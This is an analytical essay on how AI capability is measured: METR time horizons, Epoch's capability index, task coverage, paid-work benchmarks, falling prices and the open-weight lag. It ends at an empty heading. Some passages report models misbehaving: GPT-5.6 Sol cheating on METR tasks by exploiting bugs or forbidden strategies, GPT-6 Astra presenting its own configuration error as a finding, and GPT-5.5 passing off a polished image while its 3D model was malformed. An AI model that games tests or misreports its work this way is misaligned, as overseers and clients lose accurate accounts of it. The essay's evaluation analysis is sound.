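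The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they have clear instructions and a computer can score them. METR found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR has found similar growth outside software, but from very different starting levels.

The human timings are less certain than the published horizons imply. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all human times by the same factor leaves the ratios between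 horizons unchanged. An error that grew with task length would change those ratios. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, long tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether this happened.

### Why the measure broke down in 2026

METR's tasks became too easy to measure the most capable models reliably. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". In May, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

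The formula shows why the estimates became so unstable. If a model succeeds on a proportion *p* of tasks of length *t*, its horizon is *t* × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/*β*). If *β* stays at 0.6 and the longest tasks all take 16 hours, a model that solves half of them has a horizon of 16 hours, one that solves 70% has a horizon of 66 hours, and one that solves 85% has a horizon of 288 hours. Going from 70% to 85% would take fewer than five more tasks out of 31, yet it more than quadruples the horizon, and a few broken or badly worded tasks could change the estimate by as much.

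Cheating made capability even harder to measure. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It tried three ways of scoring those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
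|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Each rule is open to doubt. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense for measuring whether the model did the task properly, but the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Under this rule, Sol came out slightly behind Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out is less neutral than it seems, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

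METR did not consider any of the three results robust. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on further benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. That was probably sensible, but an evaluator who relies on the trend will be slow to notice a model that departs from it.

METR's latest update, published on November 20, 2026, adds much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in the full title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would have become about 46 hours by Astra's release in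 September, so the two results are consistent. The comparison is loose, though, because the tasks have changed and the human times for the new long ones are partly estimates.

METR also added tasks that a computer can't easily grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Extending the scale therefore restores the measurement only for work with checkable answers.

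### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

The two scales give very different impressions of how fast AI is improving. The best ECI score has risen more or less in a straight line, while time horizons have grown exponentially. But they largely agree about the models. Ho and colleagues found that their ability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, through the formula

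time horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58).

They estimated that the ability of the best models was rising by 0.55 units a year. According to the formula, this steady rise makes the time horizon grow exponentially, by a factor of about 7.6 a year, so it doubles roughly every four months.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) finds the same ambiguity in chess. Elo ratings, which rank players by their results against each other, are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. Doubling a player's strength on that measure doubles their odds of beating a given opponent. Ord points out that researchers describe chess programs' progress as linear because they measure it in Elo, but they could just as well say that the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. In general, if a measure *A* grows exponentially, log *A* grows linearly.

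This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how *much* better AI is getting. Suppose Epoch AI replaced every ability *C* with *C′* = e^*C* and every difficulty *D* with *D′* = e^*D*. Its equation would become

score = *C′*^*α* / (*C′*^*α* + *D′*^*α*),

which predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. On the new scale, though, a steady gain of 0.55 units a year becomes growth of 73% a year. No benchmark result could show which version is right. The data put the models in order, and the choice of equation then determines the distances between them.

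Epoch AI says its scale is linear, so a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. This caveat is important because there is no independent measure of impressiveness to check the claim against.

Measuring capability in hours doesn't settle which scale to use either. METR estimated a time horizon of a little under five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to hours, this one update would have been a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, because the figure more than doubled. That seems odd for a version change. One possible explanation is that the time a person needs rises very steeply as a task gets harder for them, in which case the logarithm of the time is closer to what people mean by difficulty.

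Even on a logarithmic scale, equal increases in the time a task takes humans may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere it rose almost in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

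These scales can be useful without measuring some true quantity of capability. An hour of a programmer's work has a price, so an employer can care about METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI completes without believing that a model with twice the horizon is twice as intelligent. On a given benchmark, each extra point on Epoch AI's ECI multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount, at least if the logistic curve fits. These justifications apply only to certain computer tasks for METR's scale and to benchmark questions for Epoch AI's.

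### Which claims survive

Any sensible rescaling keeps the models in the same order, so a model that is ahead of another by more than the error is still ahead after rescaling. Rescaling also preserves time lags. A model that reaches in June the score its rival had in January is five months behind, whether the scale uses points, hours or logarithms. Ho and colleagues found in 2025 that the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is easier to interpret as four to five months of progress at the trend rate.

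The doubling time of METR's horizon is still valid as a statement about human hours on a particular kind of task, but it does not justify the claim that "AI capability doubles every four months," which treats hours as the measure of capability itself.

Claims about acceleration need more care because they depend on the scale. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an assessment from earlier in November in which METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence includes Anthropic's progress on the ECI. But even if raw ability had risen by a constant 0.55 units a year throughout, average progress since October 2025 would still be about double that of the earlier period on the exponential version of the scale, which predicts the same benchmark scores. "Twice as fast" therefore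 means twice as fast in ECI points, and a different scale could enlarge or shrink the difference.

Evidence of a sudden change of pace depends less on the choice of scale than evidence of a gradual one. Ho and colleagues found a possible break in April 2024, when progress went from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. A smooth rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after a break by the same amount, so their ratio stays the same. However, a change in the tests could also produce an apparent break. Many benchmarks from around that time focused on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which were also the strengths of the new models. Fithian's flat stretch could have a similar effect on time horizons, because progress would seem to speed up as models crossed it, even if their ability rose steadily.

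Ord identifies another claim that usually holds whether researchers use a measure or its logarithm. Some theorists ask whether self-improving AI could produce growth that heads towards infinity by a particular date. If a measure does that, its logarithm does too. But the measure has to be one that matters. A model that completed every task of METR's kind with perfect reliability, however long the task, could have an infinite time horizon and still be unable to learn from experience or do original work.

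A high position on either scale is also weak evidence that a model can do any particular job well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

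## Measuring how many kinds of work AI can do

Neither a capability index nor a time horizon for software shows an employer how much of an office's work AI could do. Task coverage comes closer. It is the share of a fixed list of tasks that AI completes to a stated standard at a given date. Give each task *i* a weight *wᵢ*, with the weights adding up to 1, and let *pᵢ*(*t*) be the chance that the best available system completes the task at date *t*. If *r* is the required reliability, then

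coverage(*t*) = the sum of *wᵢ* over every task with *pᵢ*(*t*) ≥ *r*.

Repeating the measurement on the same list gives a curve that shows ability spreading from one kind of work to another.

### Five domains with one doubling time

Suppose an office does five kinds of work. In each, AI's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, doubles every four months, but the starting horizons differ. If the bar is a task that takes a person eight hours, AI reaches it in each kind of work after 4 × log₂(8 hours ÷ starting horizon) months.

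| Domain | Starting horizon | Passes in month | Share of hours | Hourly pay | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 4 hours | 4 | 10% | $100 | 25% |
| Data analysis | 2 hours | 8 | 15% | $80 | 30% |
| Report writing | 1 hour | 12 | 15% | $40 | 15% |
| Record keeping | 15 minutes | 20 | 20% | $20 | 10% |
| Operating office software | 3¾ minutes | 28 | 40% | $20 | 20% |

The last domain passes two years after the first, even though all five improve at the same speed. The lag is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the ratio between the starting levels, which here is 4 × log₂(64) = 24 months. If horizons doubled every two months, the lag would be one year. So a domain can be far behind even if it is improving as fast as the others.

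When AI can do "half the work" depends on how domains are weighted. It is month 8 if they are weighted by wages, month 12 if they count equally, and month 20 if they are weighted by hours. Someone worried about how many people AI could displace would probably choose hours, while a company estimating its possible savings would choose wages.

The list of domains matters as much. If the office's consultants split programming into three domains, equally weighted coverage in month 4 rises from one in five to three in seven, or 43%, even though the AI hasn't changed. If they instead add a sixth domain that AI can't do at all, such as inspecting buildings, coverage can't rise above 83%.

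For a model like Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, raising the required reliability from 50% to 80% adds log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. This delays every date in the table by 13 months and reduces coverage in month 12 from 60% to zero.

Researchers disagree about which kinds of work belong on the list. Many start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose domains that way or by their share of GDP. Their test has 206 tasks in 11 domains where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and it leaves out government and real estate. They argue that for many tasks, a top model is already not worth its price. Their approach is sensible for tracking the best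 models, but the score is a poor measure of breadth because the list leaves out work where AI has had less effect. Other lists cover a single field, such as Epoch AI's draft list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, which includes a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate each task.

### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the same reasoning to real data. METR took nine benchmarks for which it could find or estimate how long the tasks take people, and fitted its usual curve to AI models' published scores.

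For science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. In computer use, where an AI has to click through websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. With a doubling time of four months, that puts computer use 21 to 27 months behind, and METR put the lag at about two years. Inaccurate mouse clicks may account for some of the gap. The creators of OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, had traced 75% of the failures they examined to such clicks.

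Tesla's self-driving software was the outlier, with a doubling time of about 20 months. A difference in doubling times matters more than a difference in starting levels, because the lag grows with each doubling. If driving and programming started level, driving would take 16 months longer to double once and four years longer to double three times. METR nevertheless found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

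In some domains the method failed because longer tasks were hardly any harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline gives a meaningless horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that questions about long videos take about as many steps to answer as questions about short ones. Price was also a poor guide to difficulty on a benchmark of freelance coding jobs, where METR found no significant relationship between what a job paid and whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it.

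The estimates are rough. The researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on one set of mathematics problems, and for another METR worked out how long contestants ought to spend on each question. Where METR had only a model's overall score, it assumed that the curve was as steep as in its own software tasks. The choice of domains probably makes progress look faster than it is across the economy, because benchmark tasks are easy to score and therefore easy to train on. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that these benchmarks barely test the skills those jobs require.

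Computer use has kept improving since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR used the original OSWorld, so these scores can't extend its trend line.

### The OECD's scales

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, describes levels of AI ability in words instead of timing tasks. Its AI Capability Indicators cover nine domains. Three concern the physical world: vision, handling objects, and robotics. The other six are language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking (with metacognition), and learning and memory.

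Each domain has five levels, which the OECD relates to human skills. In language, keyword search is at level 1. A system at level 5 can learn any language from a small amount of data and keeps learning.

The OECD's experts placed the most advanced language models at about level 3 in language and GPT-4o at level 2 in social interaction. They also placed Sony's robot dog Aibo at level 2 in social interaction, since it has a body and a basic identity but is bad at solving social problems, whereas GPT-4o has a strong social memory but no body. In problem solving, they rated language models at level 3 for coping with problems in everyday language but at about level 1 for the kinds of problem the models could reliably handle.

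These ratings don't apply to the models of late 2026, but the scales may stay useful for longer. The upper levels of problem solving depend mostly on the common sense and social understanding needed to turn a messy situation into a defined problem. A mathematical conjecture is already stated exactly, so even a famous proof might not raise a system's level. Noticing that a child is being bullied would be better evidence of a higher level, since the OECD puts that kind of problem at level 5. The indicators can therefore help identify what AI still lacks. They are much less useful for forecasting, because the distance between levels has no fixed size and so nobody can fit a trend line to the ratings.

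The OECD published the indicators in beta form and expects researchers and psychologists to help revise them. The evidence behind them is uneven. There are thousands of tests for language, but few benchmarks capture the full complexity of social interaction, and the OECD found no comprehensive one for creativity. In those two domains, the ratings rely heavily on experts' judgement of a few example systems.

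### Tests built from paid work

Other studies start from work that somebody pays for. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) bases its tasks on the work of professionals in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses completed projects bought from freelancers and gives AI agents the same briefs and files. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, 2026) turns O\*NET's task descriptions into written exercises for 41 language models.

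| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 44 occupations, with 220 tasks made public | 240 projects in 23 categories | 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks |
| Graders | Industry experts, plus a less reliable automated grader | Three trained evaluators per project, by majority vote | Workers with experience of the task |
| Standard | Comparison with a professional's work | At least as good as the professional's work, and acceptable to a client | Usable without edits |
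| Result | Best models "approaching industry experts" (2025) | Best agent completes 15.8% (July 2026) | Best models succeed at just over 70% of 1.5-hour tasks (third quarter of 2025) |

In October 2025, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed only 2.5% of projects, around the time the best models in the MIT study were passing 70% of tasks. Much of this difference comes from the tasks. The MIT prompts contained all the necessary information and limited answers to 700 words. The Remote Labor Index used freelance projects that took people a median of 11.5 hours, and many called for 3D models, animations or audio files. The MIT study's passing standard was also low. Across all models and tasks, evaluators rated 60% of answers at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's, and only 27% better than an average worker's.

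The way each study filtered tasks also widens the gap between their results. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, which removed much of what AI can't do. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, including back-end programming, which is one of AI's strengths. They also excluded work with clients or in teams, where AI might do worse.

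Weighting projects by price also changes the results of the Remote Labor Index. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 that all the projects were worth, so the ones it completed were cheaper than average. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%) but earned less ($858 against $1,180). Either model could reasonably be ranked higher, depending on whether projects are weighted equally or by price.

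According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. If the percentages refer to all 240 projects, the record rose from 6 completed projects to 38 in less than a year, before GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2 came out. Better models account for only part of the increase. The newer agents worked with a separate "critic" agent that checked each deliverable and sent it back for revision. They could also spend $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with the $30 limit that Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives for the earlier agents.

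The grading is careful but expensive, and its reliability is hard to judge. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in the original tests, but nearly every project failed, and two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every deliverable marked as a success, which is better evidence that those few successes were real. They expect evaluators to agree less often as AI's work becomes more complex.

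The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human graders with an AI judge, which it adjusted until the judge's overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human one, at about 3%. The judge then passed far too many of the newer models' projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one of GPT-5.5's projects, the client had asked for a picture of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude, malformed model. A grader would notice this only by opening the 3D file, and AI judges are still bad at operating that kind of software.

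A test can avoid this problem by including only work with checkable results, but it then covers less. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks of this kind from 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon passes the most, 45.9%, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%, a difference of four tasks. Gemini's average score, which gives credit for partly correct work, is 77.4%.

### Sudden waves or a rising tide

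Coverage could grow in two ways. In what Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave, AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at one narrow band of tasks, then at the next. In a rising tide, it gets gradually better at almost everything. They tested which pattern fits by measuring how steeply AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A steep fall would point to a crashing wave, because each improvement would mostly affect tasks near the edge of what AI can do, while a nearly flat curve would point to a rising tide, with improvements reaching short and long tasks alike.

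They found that success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people reduced the odds of success by about a quarter, enough to lower a 60% success rate to 53%. When they refitted METR's original software data, the same increase reduced the odds by about two-thirds, enough to lower a 60% success rate to 34%. Newer models were better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length, while larger models had their biggest advantage over smaller ones on short tasks.

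Mertens and colleagues mostly couldn't explain away the difference between their results and METR's. Removing METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its slope. Errors in the MIT evaluators' time estimates could flatten a curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap. The difference most likely comes from the kind of work, since METR's tasks mostly have definite answers and office work often doesn't. The Remote Labor Index supports this, because its success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a professional, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

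A flat curve makes doubling times treacherous. The MIT data imply that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's four. But

doubling time = slope × log₁₀ 2 ÷ yearly gain in the log-odds of success.

With a slope of 0.27, a doubling time of 2.7 months corresponds to a gain of about 0.36 a year. The same gain on METR's slope of 1.08 would give a doubling time of nearly 11 months. Mertens and colleagues recognise this problem and prefer to report success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. At that pace, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, and models would do most of the tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88–97% of the time by 2030. They consider this scenario fast because growth in computing power may slow. But the newest models they tested are from 2025, so the forecast leaves out the past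 year's progress.

The MIT study also concludes that workers are less likely to be "blindsided" by AI. The evidence for that is weaker, because a smooth average can hide abrupt changes. For example, AI might go from always failing to always completing each of 100 tasks, with each task changing in a single model release. If ten tasks changed with each release, in an order unrelated to their length, average success would rise by ten points per release at every length. The chart would show a steady rise, but each worker would see a task go from safe to automated with a single release. Something like this happens in software, where GPT-5 was consistently right on some tasks near its time horizon and consistently wrong on others. In the MIT study, only five of the 41 models attempted each example, so it is hard to follow any one task from failure to success.

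The evidence for broad, gradual improvement is more convincing for whole fields of work. Success rates ranged only from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, and newer models improved on older ones by similar amounts in most fields. The repair figure covers only tasks with a substantial written part, so it doesn't show that AI can do physical repairs. A government planning retraining programmes can reasonably expect broad, gradual pressure on office work, but a translator or bookkeeper would learn more from a test of their own tasks.

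### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI ran such a test on its own staff's work. For the first round, in October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used the criteria Epoch AI would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% meant the task could be handed over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and that a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

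The models may have met the easier criteria, so an average of 65% does not mean that AI was 65% of the way to automating the job. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models, so one wrong setting invalidated its conclusion.

In the November round, Hong found a difference that didn't show up in the ECI. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the index, but Astra averaged 65% on Epoch AI's tasks, 17 points behind Fable. Neither model met the employee standard on any task, so both had zero coverage, and that measure didn't show the difference either. The result changes under a lower standard, because two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

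The zero also depends on which tasks were on the list. Before the October test, Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. Dropping the task made sense for a test of what AI still can't do, but a coverage curve can rise only if the tasks that AI has mastered stay on the list. If Hong and colleagues had kept it as a twelfth task and counted a usually acceptable chart as a pass, Fable 5.1's coverage would have been 8%.

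## How fast a new capability becomes cheap and widely available

Task coverage counts a task as soon as the best system can do it, whatever the cost. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model achieved a breakthrough score on the ARC-AGI puzzles. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running it at high effort cost about $3,000 per puzzle, which few people would pay. A company can demonstrate an ability for the first time with one system and a large enough budget, but the ability becomes widely available only once the price falls to what ordinary users will pay and someone offers them the system.

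Price at fixed performance shows how quickly a capability gets cheaper. The open-weight delay is how long it takes for a model that anyone can download, run and modify to match the best closed models, which people can use only on the developer's terms.

### The price of reaching a fixed score

Price at fixed performance is the lowest cost per question, on a given date, among the models that reach a chosen score. The cost per question is the number of tokens used (the word fragments a model reads and writes) times the price per token. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens on a question, while a new one with the same score costs $2 per million and uses 4,000. The price per token has fallen by 80%, but the cost per question has fallen by only 20%, from 1 cent to 0.8 cents.

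*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, with Luke Emberson, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, tracks the price of achieving fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or roughly 13-fold per year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this is six times as fast as the fall in the price of computing.

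The price of scoring about 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, has fallen faster than the average of 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could achieve that score for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the decline at roughly 725-fold. At the average rate, the price would have fallen only 47-fold in 18 months.

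Gundlach and colleagues held quality constant with a regression instead of a fixed threshold. They fitted prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to the equation

ln(price) = *a* + *b* × ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) + *c* × *t*,

where *s* is a model's score and *t* is time in years. The *b* term accounts for the extra cost of better models, so *c* measures how the price changes when the score stays the same, and the price falls by a factor of e^(−*c*) a year. In their main analysis, they left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

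The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics, results summarised as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it was based on only 13 data points, and the 90% interval ran from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly 50%.

These figures are much lower than some earlier estimates. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price per token of reaching various milestones was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Gundlach and colleagues say their figures differ mainly because they count the extra tokens that newer models use, start from a later date and include more models.

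How fast the price falls also depends heavily on the chosen score. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to how soon any particular ability will become affordable.

### Why official price indices miss most of the fall

Statistical agencies usually track the price of the same software product from month to month. This works badly for AI because companies tend to release a cheaper model and leave the old one's price unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues found only one proprietary model in their data whose price had changed.

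*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared the two approaches using more than 21,000 posted prices. It found that prices fell by about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026 under the agencies' method, but roughly halved each year after adjusting for quality.

Halving is still far slower than a 5-fold or 13-fold fall. The most likely reason is that Zhu's index covers a wide range of models, while the faster estimates track the cheapest ones that are good enough. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the yearly fall on GPQA Diamond also shrank, from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold overall and from 4.6-fold to 1.2-fold for open-weight models alone. A firm can expect savings closer to the fast estimates if it regularly switches to the cheapest adequate model, but it may save much less if it stays with one supplier.

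### Hardware, algorithms and competition

AI gets cheaper when chips improve, when models need less computation for the same result, and when sellers accept smaller profits. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The researchers divided the rate at which open-weight prices fell by the rate of hardware improvement and attributed the rest to algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data and designs that use only part of the model for each token. Prices fell faster across all models than across open-weight models alone, and the difference gives a rough measure of the effect of competition.

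| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| **All three multiplied** | **5.3** | **11.7** |

The hardware factor is the most reliable. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 chip gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, an improvement of about 1.5-fold a year over nine years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 1.3 for hardware and notes that the factor of 3 for algorithms is close to the rate at which training has become more efficient.

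The estimate for algorithms is less certain than that agreement suggests. Its 90% interval on GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8, and including every open-weight model in the sample lowers the factor to 0.85, which would mean no progress. The competition factor is a residual, so it also includes the effects of any other differences between open and closed models.

### A billion-dollar workload, ten years later

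Genewein and colleagues project that computing costs will fall by a factor of four each year. They multiply a factor of 1.5 for hardware by a factor of 3 for algorithms and round down, leaving out competition. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 billion/4^*n* after *n* years.

| Years from now | Total fall | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024-fold | $977,000 |
| 6 | 4,096-fold | $244,000 |
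| 8 | 65,536-fold | $15,300 |
| 10 | 1,048,576-fold | $954 |

Small changes in how fast the cost falls make a large difference over a decade. After ten years, the workload would still cost about $17,000 if its cost fell by two-thirds each year, and nearly $1 million if it only halved each year.

Genewein and colleagues use the term "cognitive industrialisation" for mental work becoming a commodity, an idea they base on this trend. Buyers could switch between suppliers of standardised mental work, as they can with factory-made goods. Their examples of work that AI can already do include rewriting a 500,000-line program in another programming language in under two weeks, and finding and drafting patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. They imagine that almost anyone could launch a project like these for a few dollars.

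They think some version of this is highly plausible even if the trends last only five more years. But they give reasons why costs might fall more slowly than they project. A large share of useful work may need newer models that use much more computation, and AI companies may use their extra computing power for research instead of serving customers. Tasks that still need people would become bottlenecks. Checking the output could be one of them, since lowering the cost of a run doesn't lower the cost of an expert's time.

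Prices might not fall when costs do. In 2026 Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply, which could let sellers keep prices up.

### How far behind open-weight models are

When training costs fall, other developers can build their own version of a capability. Training costs were already falling before today's language models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019.

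The simplest version of the open-weight delay comes from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*:

delay = *D* − *T*.

*D* is the open model's release date, and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as well. The result depends on the test, as the figures for GLM-5.2 show. The Chinese company Z.ai released this open-weight model in June 2026. CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, tested it in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

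| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's general index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Attack on a simulated company network (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Epoch AI found that in general capability, the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The open model only had to score higher in 5% of the resampled datasets to count as level. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the delay rose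 to six months.

The measured delay depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI when it came out on April 20, 2026, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on its release on November 18, 2025. By estimated score, Kimi was at least five months behind. But the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap heavily, so a more lenient rule could treat the models as equals and shorten the delay.

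Open-weight models were 8 ECI points behind on average. At Epoch AI's trend rate of 14 points a year, that is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter estimate.

More recent results also suggest that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six or seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In September, the delay was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card take longer to catch up, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that they did so within a year.

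Measuring the gap between open and closed models in months understates a sudden jump at first. If a closed model improves suddenly, the gap in points widens that day, but the delay grows by only one day per day until the next open release. AISI found that the cybersecurity delay had narrowed to 4–7 months from 6–10 months in 2025. It cautioned that this did not show whether open models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

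### How training to the test hides the gap

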